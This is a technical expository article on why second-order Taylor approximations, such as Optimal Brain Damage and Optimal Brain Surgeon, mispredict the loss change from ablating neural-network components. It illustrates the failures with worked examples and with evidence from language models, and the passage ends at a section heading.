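# Where quadratic approximations of the loss fail to predict the effect of ablating parts of a neural network

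## How a quadratic estimate of an ablation is made, and what it assumes

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over many examples. To find out what one part of a trained network contributes, researchers usually ablate it, which means they remove it and run the network again. The loss after the ablation minus the loss before it is the measured loss change. The part, or component, may be a single weight, a neuron, a filter in an image network, an attention head (one of the units a transformer uses to pass information between positions in a text) or a direction in the space of all weights.

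Measuring the effects of ablation directly takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own run. *Skeletonization*, a late-1980s paper by Mozer and Smolensky, defined a unit's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it, then looked for a faster method because measuring each unit would take a complete pass through the training set. Testing attention heads one at a time takes one run per head, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) puts at 144 for BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Almost anyone can do 144 runs, but testing the same heads in pairs takes 10,296, and nobody can test the weights of a large language model one by one.

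A quadratic estimate predicts the loss change without running the ablated network, using the first and second derivatives of the loss at the intact network. Engineers wanted such predictions for pruning, which aims to make a network smaller while keeping it working as well as before. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network does what it does, use them mainly to rank many components with little compute, so that they can run real ablations on the highest-ranked ones. They also use second derivatives to look for directions in weight space that matter to the loss, since these may not line up with any single neuron or head.

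### What an ablation puts in a component's place

Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, but there is no obvious equivalent for the output of a neuron or head, because later layers still need a value to compute with. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) puts it, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses a constant chosen to minimize the loss after removal.

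Zero is the simplest value to substitute for an ablated activation, but it is arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it, though it acknowledges that zero is not inherently neutral for an activation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference mean and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this as an advantage of mean and resample ablation, because they delete what varies within a task and keep what is constant across it, such as generic grammar processing.

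The choice of replacement can greatly affect the result. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components that its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, zero, mean and resample replacement gave results within seven points of one another. But when it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases under zero replacement and 3 percent under resampling. Zeroing had also deleted the components that pushed against the prediction. A measured loss change therefore applies only to the replacement used, and an estimate of that change has to use the same replacement.

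### The Taylor expansion

In one variable, a smooth function near a point $x$ satisfies $f(x+h) \approx f(x) + f'(x)h + \tfrac12 f''(x)h^2$. A loss $L$ depends on many weights, which one can stack into a vector $w$. The slope becomes the gradient $g$, a vector with one slope per weight. The second derivative becomes the Hessian $H$, a square matrix whose entry $H_{ij}$ records how the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. Diagonal entries give the curvature along single weights, and the rest describe how weights interact. For any change $\delta$ in the weights,

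$$L(w+\delta) - L(w) = g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + R.$$

The left side is the measured loss change. On the right, the gradient term $g^\top\delta$ and the curvature term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ add up to the quadratic estimate. The remainder $R$ contains the third-order and higher terms, which the estimate leaves out.

To ablate a set $C$ of weights, put $\delta_i = -w_i$ for each weight in $C$ and $\delta_i = 0$ elsewhere:

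$$\text{quadratic estimate} = -\sum_{i\in C} g_i w_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in C} w_i H_{ij} w_j .$$

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) writes out this expansion for the weights it prunes from a language model, and uses it to explain that a ranking by the gradient term alone can miss weights whose importance appears only when they are removed together with others. The products $w_iH_{ij}w_j$ with $i \neq j$ contain that information.

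The same expansion works for activations. If a component's output is $a$ and the ablation replaces it with $\tilde a$, the change is $\tilde a - a$, and the derivatives are those of the loss with respect to the activation. The change is $-a$ for zero ablation and $\mu - a$ for mean ablation, where $\mu$ is the mean output. For resampling, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends averaging the effects of many replacements, and it warns that the result differs from mean ablation, which averages the activations instead. The gradient terms for the two ablations agree on average, so a first-order estimate gives the same average effect for both. The average curvature term for resampling equals the one for mean ablation plus $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H_a\Sigma)$, where $H_a$ is the Hessian with respect to the activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the replacements. This extra term is negative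 if the curvature is negative.

People choose which parts of the formula to compute based on how much computation each part takes. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, gives the gradient for every weight. The Hessian of a network with $n$ weights has $n^2$ entries, about $5\times10^{19}$ for a model with 7 billion weights. As *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) explains, a Hessian-vector product returns $Hv$ for a chosen direction $v$ without building the matrix, and takes far less computation than the full Hessian. Taking $v = \delta$ gives the curvature term for one ablation exactly. But each component needs its own product, so the computation grows with the number of components, and most methods therefore replace the Hessian with something easier to compute.

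Curvature is also used to find interpretable directions. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) notes that the Hessian can be approximated from Jacobians, matrices of first derivatives of a network's outputs, and that interpretability work uses related objects. For example, the Local Interaction Basis looks for interpretable directions in activation space partly by aligning them with the directions to which the next layer responds most. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits weight matrices into subcomponents and defines their importance by ablation. A subcomponent is unimportant on an input if it can be ablated by any amount, partly or fully, without changing the output. Derivatives at the intact network describe only the effect of the first small step of such an ablation.

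### Gates, weights and activations

Mozer and Smolensky attached to each unit a multiplier, or gate, that is 1 when the unit is intact and 0 when it is gone. The gate is only a device for taking derivatives, and its value stays at 1. If a component's output is $a$ and its gate is $m$, later layers receive $ma$. Removal changes $m$ by $-1$, and the whole expansion collapses to one variable:

$$L(m{=}0) - L(m{=}1) \approx -L'(1) + \tfrac12 L''(1), \qquad L'(1) = a^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \quad L''(1) = a^\top H_a\, a .$$

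Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put such a gate on every attention head and scored each head by the absolute value of the gate derivative, averaged over examples. One forward and one backward pass score all heads on a batch. The absolute value keeps derivatives of opposite sign from cancelling across examples, but it also discards the direction of the effect, so the score ranks heads and does not predict a change in loss. When heads were removed in this order, BERT's performance did not drop noticeably until about 40 percent were gone, and the order worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each head separately. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) keeps the same first-order score and bounds the rest of the loss increase with a quadratic term that grows with the size of the heads' activations and of the output matrix.

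A head or neuron can thus be removed through its gate, its activation, or its weights. Zeroing the weights that carry its output onward has the same effect as closing the gate or zeroing the activation, and the exact quadratic estimates also agree because the output is proportional to those weights. The estimates can differ when the ablation zeroes more weights than it needs to. Suppose a researcher zeroes both the value matrix and the output matrix of a head, which together determine what the head writes once its attention pattern is fixed. The measured loss change is the same as when only the output matrix is zeroed, but scaling both matrices by $m$ scales the head's output by $m^2$, so the gradient term is twice as large. If the gradient term is not zero and the curvature terms do not offset the difference, the two estimates for the same removal disagree, and at least one of them is wrong.

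Another reason to be careful when zeroing a neuron's incoming weights is that a sigmoid unit with no bias then outputs one half, not zero.

Mozer and Smolensky used only the gradient term, and found that it failed with the squared error they had trained on. In their small test network, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered fifteen cases and another handled a single exception. Squared error ranked the two units in the wrong order, with a relevance of 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The gradient of the squared error is almost zero on examples the network has already fitted, however much a unit contributes. Measuring relevance with the absolute error, while still training on the squared error, corrected the ranking, with 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. The alternative is to keep the squared error and include second derivatives.

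### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla took this approach in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). They defined a weight's saliency, the score a pruning method uses to rank components for removal, as the change in the loss when that weight is deleted, and they judged measuring it directly too laborious. Their network for reading handwritten digits had about 2,600 adjustable parameters, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, which was already too many at the time.

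They cut the expansion down with three approximations. The "diagonal" approximation ignores interactions, so that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the separate costs. The "extremal" approximation supposes that training has reached a local minimum, where the gradient is zero. The "quadratic" approximation drops the remainder. Only the diagonal part of the curvature term survives, and with $\delta_k = -w_k$ the saliency is

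$$s_k = \tfrac12 H_{kk} w_k^2 .$$

A procedure much like ordinary backpropagation finds all the diagonal entries of the Hessian with about as much computation as a gradient requires. The practitioner then deletes some low-saliency weights, retrains and repeats.

Saliency depends on curvature as well as size, so the smallest weight is not always the best one to prune. A weight of 0.1 with curvature 400 has a saliency of 2, while a weight of 1 with curvature 1 has a saliency of 0.5. The second weight is the better one to delete, although it is ten times larger.

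### Optimal Brain Surgeon

In 1993 Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to the diagonal approximation because the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they had examined, with many off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps those entries and also lets all the other weights change to compensate when weight $q$ is set to zero. It finds the smallest loss increase by minimising $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ over weight changes $\delta$, subject to $\delta_q = -w_q$.

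With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives $H\delta = -\lambda e_q$, where $e_q$ is the vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. So $\delta = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$. The constraint then fixes $\lambda = w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, and substitution yields

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} .$$

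Optimal Brain Surgeon still drops the gradient term and the remainder. It also drops the part of the Hessian that depends on the gap between target and output, leaving the Gauss–Newton matrix. Optimal Brain Damage is the special case in which the Hessian is diagonal. Magnitude pruning, Damage and Surgeon each deleted a different weight from a nine-weight network trained to compute exclusive-or, and only the network pruned by Surgeon could still do the task.

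The compensating update is useful for compression and misleading for interpretation. Take two weights, both equal to 1, with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the quadratic model, zeroing the first weight and leaving the second unchanged increases the loss by $\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot1^2 = 1$. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the second weight to 1.5, which reduces the predicted increase to 0.75. An interpretability ablation doesn't change the remaining weights, so the correct prediction for it is 1.

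The same gap exists for whole components. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) extends the Surgeon formula to rows and columns of the weight matrices in language models. Its estimated loss increase from removing a set $C$ of weights has the form $\tfrac12 w_C^\top\big([H^{-1}]_{CC}\big)^{-1}w_C$, where $H$ is the curvature matrix. For an ablation that leaves the other weights unchanged, the estimate is instead $\tfrac12 w_C^\top H_{CC}w_C$. When $H$ is positive definite, the first is never larger than the second. A low Surgeon score means that adjusting the remaining weights could compensate for removing the component, but the network may still depend on it heavily without that adjustment.

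### The four assumptions

These methods rest on four assumptions, and a given estimate may need all of them or only some.

A quadratic estimate assumes that the change to the weights is small, because a Taylor expansion is reliable only near the point where the derivatives are taken. Compression methods take the derivatives at the original weights and evaluate the expansion at the altered ones, as *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) explains. In ablation the distance between the two can be large, since each chosen weight moves by its entire value. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of pruning, state the condition more exactly, saying that the Hessian must stay constant along the whole path of the removal. Hassibi and Stork recognised the risk of large changes and noted that a small constant in their calculation of the inverse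 Hessian has the side benefit of penalising them. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) computes second-order terms more carefully than most of its predecessors but still relies on the assumption, because it discards all higher-order terms.

Methods that leave out the gradient term, such as Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, assume that the gradient is zero. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues make the same assumption for language models, but they say the term may not be zero in practice and offer an optional correction. Keeping the gradient term removes the need for the assumption and takes little extra computation.

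The estimate assumes that the loss has no negative curvature in any direction. This holds at a true local minimum, and Le Cun and colleagues concluded that deleting weights there can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. If the Hessian has both negative and positive eigenvalues, the curvature term can predict that damage lowers the loss, and the minimisation in Optimal Brain Surgeon may have no minimum. Of the 96 encoder heads in a translation model, Michel and colleagues found 8 whose removal significantly changed translation quality, and half of those removals improved it. They measured quality on test data, not training loss, so the result does not refute the assumption, but a saliency that can never be negative cannot predict such an improvement.

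Finally, the estimate assumes that the matrix used in place of the Hessian is close to it. *Optimal Brain Damage* uses the Hessian's diagonal, and *Optimal Brain Surgeon* uses the Gauss–Newton matrix. Most later work uses a Fisher matrix, which is an average of outer products of gradients with themselves and needs no second derivatives. According to Hoefler and colleagues, this substitution is sound when the model's output distribution matches that of the data. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* says that the required conditions are essentially never met in practice. A poor substitute can also make the estimate for a gate differ from the estimate for the weights, because a diagonal approximation over a head's output weights ignores their interactions, while the gate's second derivative includes them all.

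### A network with two weights

A very small network makes it possible to check each assumption by hand. It has one input, fixed at 1, one hidden unit without a nonlinearity, and one output. Weight $a$ leads into the hidden unit and weight $b$ leads out of it, so the output is $ab$. The target is 4 and the loss is

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12(ab-4)^2 .$$

Differentiating once and then twice gives

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} b(ab-4)\\ a(ab-4)\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-4\\ 2ab-4 & a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

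The loss is zero wherever $ab = 4$, so the minima form a curve. The settings $(2,2)$, $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ all lie on it and compute the same output, but their Hessians differ. At $(2,2)$ every entry is 4. At $(4,1)$ the diagonal entries are 1 and 16, and the off-diagonal entries are 4. Away from the curve, the gradient is zero only at the origin. The loss is a polynomial of degree four, so its Taylor expansion ends with the fourth-order term, and one can write out the remainder after the quadratic term in full.

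## Why removing a whole component is too large a step

The remainder has an exact formula for any smooth loss. Draw a straight line from the intact weights $w$ to the ablated weights $w+\delta$, let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along it, and write $\varphi(t) = L(w+t\delta)$ for the loss on the way. The slope at the start, $\varphi'(0) = g^\top\delta$, is the gradient term. The second derivative is $\varphi''(t) = \delta^\top H(w+t\delta)\,\delta$, the curvature at each point of the line. The loss change is the integral of the slope, and integration by parts turns it into

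$$L(w+\delta) - L(w) = g^\top\delta + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\delta^\top H(w+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt .$$

The factor $1-t$ appears because curvature at $t$ changes the slope over the remaining distance $1-t$, so curvature early on the line affects the final loss more than the same curvature near the end.

The quadratic estimate puts $H(w)$ in place of $H(w+t\delta)$ everywhere. Since $\int_0^1(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac12$, the integral then becomes the usual curvature term. So the estimate is exact when the curvature stays constant along the whole line, and otherwise its error is

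$$R = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\delta^\top\big[H(w+t\delta) - H(w)\big]\delta\,dt .$$

Suppose the Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, so that $\lVert H(w+t\delta)-H(w)\rVert \le Mt\lVert\delta\rVert$, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Then

$$|R| \le M\lVert\delta\rVert^3\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{M}{6}\lVert\delta\rVert^3 .$$

Zeroing $k$ weights of typical size $s$ is a step of length $s\sqrt{k}$. The error bound scales with the cube of that length, so it grows as $k^{3/2}$. An attention head that writes 64 numbers into a 768-dimensional activation has 49,152 output weights. Removing them all is a step about 222 times as long as removing one weight of the same size, and the bound is about 11 million times as large. The curvature term grows at most with the square of the step, so for large components the possible error grows faster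 than the estimate.

This is a worst case, and the real error is often far smaller. However, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* points out that pruning only a few weights does not guarantee small higher-order terms, because the network's high curvature may be concentrated on those weights.

Pruning methods such as the one in *Hessian-Aware Pruning and Optimal Neural Implant* (2021) nevertheless drop the cubic terms when removing whole channels of an image network. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) warn in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that linear and quadratic models are "extremely likely to be wrong" when the step is long. They shortened the steps by pruning some of the weights, recomputing the derivatives on the partly pruned network and repeating, which greatly reduced the measured loss change. A single head has no list of weights to remove over several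 rounds in order of importance, but one can still take derivatives at several points on the way to removal, as path integration does.

### A gate in front of a logistic loss

A loss with one gate is enough to show how large the error can be. A classifier chooses between two classes, and its score for the correct one is $b + cz$. The component contributes $c$, the rest of the network contributes $b$, and $z$ is the component's gate. The loss is

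$$\ell(z) = \log\!\big(1+e^{-(b+cz)}\big),$$

and ablation moves $z$ from 1 to 0. If $p$ is the probability that the intact classifier gives to the correct class, the gradient term is $c(1-p)$ and the curvature term is $\tfrac12c^2p(1-p)$.

| $b$ | $c$ | Score before and after | Gradient term | Curvature term | Quadratic estimate | Measured loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 → 0 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.691 |
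| −8 | 8 | 0 → −8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7.31 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 → −1 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier's confidence comes entirely from the component, so removing it reduces the classifier to chance. The estimate is almost twelve times too small because at a score of 6 the loss has saturated near zero, where it is almost flat and both derivatives are tiny. The curvature with respect to the gate rises from 0.09 at the start of the removal to 9 at the end, but the estimate uses 0.09 throughout.

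The second row starts at a score of 0, where the first row ends and $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum of one quarter. The removal moves the score into the region of confident mistakes, where the loss is almost a straight line. The curvature falls from 16 to 0.02, so the estimate is too high. In the third row, the score moves from one side of the maximum to the other, the curvature changes little, and the estimate is only 7 percent too low.

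Errors like these can rank components in the wrong order. With $b=1$ and $c=1$, the estimate is 0.17 and the true change is 0.19. The estimate makes this component look almost three times as important as the one in the first row, but removing it does only about a quarter as much damage. Averaging over many examples combines overestimates on uncertain examples with underestimates on confident ones, so the average may be roughly right even though the estimates for both kinds are wrong.

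Adding more Taylor terms does not reliably help. In the first row, the third-order term raises the estimate only from 0.059 to 0.148. In the second row, it is zero, and the fourth-order term changes the prediction from 12 to −9.3. The full series does not converge there, because the loss has a singularity in the complex plane at distance $\pi$ from a score of 0, and the step has length 8.

In real classifiers, saturation also limits how much the Hessian can add to the gradient. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) studied the loss as a function of the input image. For a ReLU network, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, they derived the Hessian as $W(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities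 and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores. When there are many classes and the network is confident, this matrix has approximately one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet images, importance maps with and without the Hessian were similar when the network was confident and differed when it was not. These maps compare two local approximations, which can agree with each other while both are far from the effect of a large change, as the two terms in the first row are.

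### One removal with two predictions

In the logistic example there was only one way to write the removal. A component made of weights can have several, and their quadratic estimates can differ widely, as in the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-4)^2$ at $a=b=2$. Setting $a$ to zero makes the output zero, as does setting both weights to zero, so the measured loss change is 8 in both cases.

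The gradient is zero there and every entry of the Hessian is 4. For zeroing $a$ alone, $\delta = (-2, 0)$ and the estimate is $\tfrac12\cdot4\cdot2^2 = 8$, which is exact, since the loss is a quadratic function of $a$ when $b$ stays fixed. For zeroing both, $\delta=(-2,-2)$ and the estimate is $\tfrac12\cdot4\cdot4^2 = 32$. The full expansion along this second line is

$$L = 32t^2 - 32t^3 + 8t^4,$$

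which gives 8 at $t=1$, but the quadratic estimate stops after the first term. Optimal Brain Damage, which adds up the separate saliencies, would predict 16.

The error is easier to see in the output. A linear approximation subtracts 4 from the output for removing $a$ and another 4 for removing $b$, giving −4. The real output is 0, because it also includes the product of the two changes, $(-2)(-2) = 4$, which the linear approximation omits. Rescaling the network does not fix this, since at $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ the predicted loss increases are still 8 for removing one weight and 32 for removing both. For a chain of $n$ weights multiplied together and fitted exactly, the quadratic estimate of the loss increase from zeroing all of them is $n^2$ times the true increase.

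*Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) derives the same product term for matrices. If the two weight matrices of a two-layer ReLU network change by $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ while the same neurons stay active, the second derivative of the output along this change is $2\,\Delta B\,D\,\Delta A\,x$, where $x$ is the input and $D$ marks the active neurons. The term is zero if only one matrix changes. For squared error, it enters the Hessian multiplied by the gap between output and target. In a network that fits its data perfectly, that gap is zero, so the term contributes nothing to the Hessian and affects the loss only through the remainder.

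The value and output matrices of an attention head multiply in the same way. Let $h(m)$ be the loss when the head's gate is $m$, so that the estimate for zeroing the output matrix alone is $-h'(1)+\tfrac12h''(1)$. With both matrices scaled by $m$ the loss is $h(m^2)$, whose first derivative at 1 is $2h'(1)$ and whose second derivative is $4h''(1)+2h'(1)$. The estimate for zeroing both is therefore

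$$-2h'(1) + \tfrac12\big(4h''(1)+2h'(1)\big) = -h'(1) + 2h''(1).$$

The curvature term cancels exactly half of the doubled gradient term. The two estimates then differ by $\tfrac32h''(1)$, so they agree only if the loss has no curvature in the gate. Neither first-order methods nor the Gauss–Newton matrix includes this correction.

The same thing happens with a ReLU neuron if a researcher zeroes its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. A sensible rule is to estimate the removal through the gate, or through the smallest set of weights that achieves it (for a head, the output matrix). This rule does not reduce the error from saturation. A paper that reports a second-order score for a head should say which matrices the score includes, so that readers can compare it with scores from other papers.

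### Kinks and normalisation layers

Everything so far assumed a smooth loss. A ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0,u)$ for an input $u$, so its slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it, and its second derivative is 0 on both sides. The second derivative does not exist at the kink, but Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) note in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* that software sets it to 0 there as well. The Hessian of a ReLU network still contains the curvature of the loss function and the products between layers, but no information about neurons switching on or off.

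Suppose a component keeps a later ReLU neuron off, and the loss equals that neuron's output. The neuron's input is $2-5z$, where ablation moves the gate $z$ from 1 to 0. At $z=1$ the input is −3, so the loss has zero slope and curvature, and the quadratic approximation predicts no change. Ablation raises the input to 2, and the loss rises by 2. If the component instead keeps the neuron on, with input $5z-2$, the approximation predicts that the loss will fall by 5, but it falls by only 3 because the neuron's output cannot go below zero.

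The integral identity still holds if one counts the jump in slope at each kink. In the first case the neuron switches on at $t=0.6$ and the slope jumps from 0 to 5, which contributes $(1-0.6)\times5 = 2$, the whole of the measured change. The second derivative of ReLU is a Dirac delta, a spike of zero width and area 1. Dauphin and colleagues obtain it as the limit of increasingly sharp versions of GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that many transformers use. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) similarly notes that the Hessian of a ReLU network is not well defined at a point but has a usable meaning under an integral. Averaging over a dataset does not recover the missing curvature. The average loss may bend smoothly, because different examples reach their kinks at different places, but the second derivatives being averaged are all zero, so their average is zero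 too.

The omission has also caused problems outside ablation. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) found that a Hessian-based measure of nonlinearity treats a ReLU network as a linear function. According to *Explaining Explanations* (2020), Hessian-based methods for detecting interactions between input features find none in ReLU networks. That paper therefore replaces ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta u})$, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) makes the same replacement without changing the learned weights.

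For an ablation, smoothing ReLU helps only when the smoothing is about as wide as the step. In the example with the neuron at −3, SoftPlus with $\beta=1$ gives an estimate of 0.80, while the true change is 2. With $\beta=10$, which approximates ReLU much more closely, the estimate is again almost zero.

GELU networks have the same difficulty in a milder form. GELU's second derivative ranges from about −0.107 to 0.797, according to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), and is positive only between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$. Suppose an ablation moves a neuron's input from −4 to 4. The quadratic approximation at −4, where the second derivative is −0.002, predicts that the neuron's output will fall by 0.06, but the output rises by 4.

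Normalisation layers are smooth almost everywhere, but they make otherwise unrelated components affect each other. LayerNorm, the usual kind in transformers, subtracts an activation's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Removing a large component reduces the standard deviation, so everything that remains gets larger. A simplified version only divides by the vector's length. If the component contributes 4 in one direction and the rest of the network contributes 3 in a perpendicular one, the length is 5 and the rest is scaled to 0.6. Removing the component raises this to 1, a rise of 0.40, but the quadratic estimate of the rise is 0.56. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that interpretability work often treats the standard deviation as a constant. This makes the layer linear but sets the predicted rise to zero.

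LayerNorm's effect on the accuracy of these approximations is less clear in practice than the algebra suggests. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared attribution patching, a first-order estimate, with actually replacing activations in GPT-2 Small and two fine-tuned versions, one of them without LayerNorm. The estimate was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm. Other nonlinearities presumably cause most of the estimate's error, but this result does not show how accurate a quadratic estimate would have been.

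### How the output of a language model changes with distance

Several experiments have measured how a model responds as a perturbation grows from a small change to a full replacement. Most alter the residual stream (the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output) at one position in the text, then compare the model's later activations or predictions with those of the unaltered run.

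In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated its early activations in random directions, keeping their length constant. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. For activations from real text, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 68 percent of its own length. They call this flat region an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel caution that the result may just mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations that no text produces.

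Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided part of that problem by moving from one real activation to another. In OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they replaced the activation $A$ after the first layer with $A+\alpha(B-A)$, where $B$ is the activation from a different prompt. They measured how far this moved the last layer's output at 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In one pair of prompts, both began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended with "very" and the other with "in". For pairs like this, as $\alpha$ increased, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped close to the second's and stayed there.

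They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. Flat regions are common but not universal. The curve was nearly straight in untrained models, and also in the smallest Qwen2 model for pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust".

This is close to a resample ablation, which goes from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ in one step. The derivatives at the start of a plateau carry almost no information about the jump. This is especially clear for the KL divergence from the intact model, which has its minimum at the intact model. The gradient term is therefore always zero, and the prediction depends entirely on the curvature at a point where the surface is nearly flat. However, Janiak and colleagues replaced everything in the residual stream at that position, which is a larger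 change than replacing what one head adds to it.

The plateaus probably come from the MLP blocks, the layers of neurons between the attention layers. In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim interpolated between prompts in GPT-2 Large and found that each additional layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper. When they froze the MLP outputs at their average over the interpolation, the plateaus vanished. Freezing the attention outputs had little effect, although attention can saturate too. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves, but it was fine-tuned from a model with LayerNorm, so it may have learned to reproduce LayerNorm's effect.

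Neurons also switched between positive and negative output more often around the jump. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, hundreds or thousands of neurons switched sign along a path that appeared to cross only one boundary. A single missed kink is therefore a poor predictor of where the output will jump.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, report measurements that bear on whether the failure lies in the distance or in the direction. They rotated activations in Gemma-2-9B towards directions that stand for a concept, such as gender or a language, and towards mixtures of two such directions. They then recorded the angle at which the output change passed a threshold. If the response depended on a quadratic form, the thresholds for all mixtures would lie on an ellipse, which corresponds to an exponent of 2 in their fit. For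 318 pairs of concept directions, the mean exponent was 2.42 and the median 2.30. Random directions gave 2.03. Exponents above 2 also appeared in five other models.

No single Hessian can reproduce an exponent above 2, but the discrepancy is modest. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a sideways displacement about 5 percent larger than the ellipse predicts. The fit allows the response to grow with distance in any way, so it does not test whether that growth is quadratic. The plateaus suggest that most of a quadratic estimate's error comes from its assumption about that growth. The choice of Gemma is slightly surprising because Janiak and colleagues had named it, without giving data, as the exception among the models they tried.

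Averaging over tokens can hide these shapes. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors of increasing length to activations in GPT-2 Small and reported the mean KL divergence over about 2 million tokens. The lengths went up to 101, which covers a full replacement, since two real activations at the sixth layer are 81.59 apart on average. But if the divergence jumps at a different length for each token, the mean rises smoothly, and Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that averaging makes the individual curves hard to see. Their results also made Heimersheim less confident in the first report's claim that directions towards other real activations are unusually sensitive, though the plateau result did not depend on that claim.

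Along some directions, most of the change in output comes early in the ablation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding by Jack Lindsey about sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split an activation into a small number of active features. Weakening a feature changed the model's output distribution almost as much as removing it. If the divergence grew quadratically, halving a feature would have only a quarter of the effect of removing it. Along such a direction, a quadratic estimate made at the intact activation would overestimate the effect of removing the feature.

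## Predicted and measured loss in pruning experiments

Pruning papers compare estimated increases in loss with measured ones across whole networks, but they do not all test the same thing. Suppose three components raise the loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 when each is removed alone, and the estimates are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The estimates rank the components correctly, which is all a pruning method needs to choose what to delete first, but they understate the damage from each removal by a factor of ten. Neither list gives the effect of removing all three together, which could be 0.7, 0.4 or 3.

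Most papers report correlations, which test the ranking of the estimates better than their size. Spearman's correlation compares the predicted and measured orderings and equals 1 when they are identical. Kendall's correlation compares them pair by pair, so without ties a value of 0.8 means that 90 percent of pairs are in the right order. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, whatever its slope. In the example above, all three equal 1 even though every estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

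### The 1990 check

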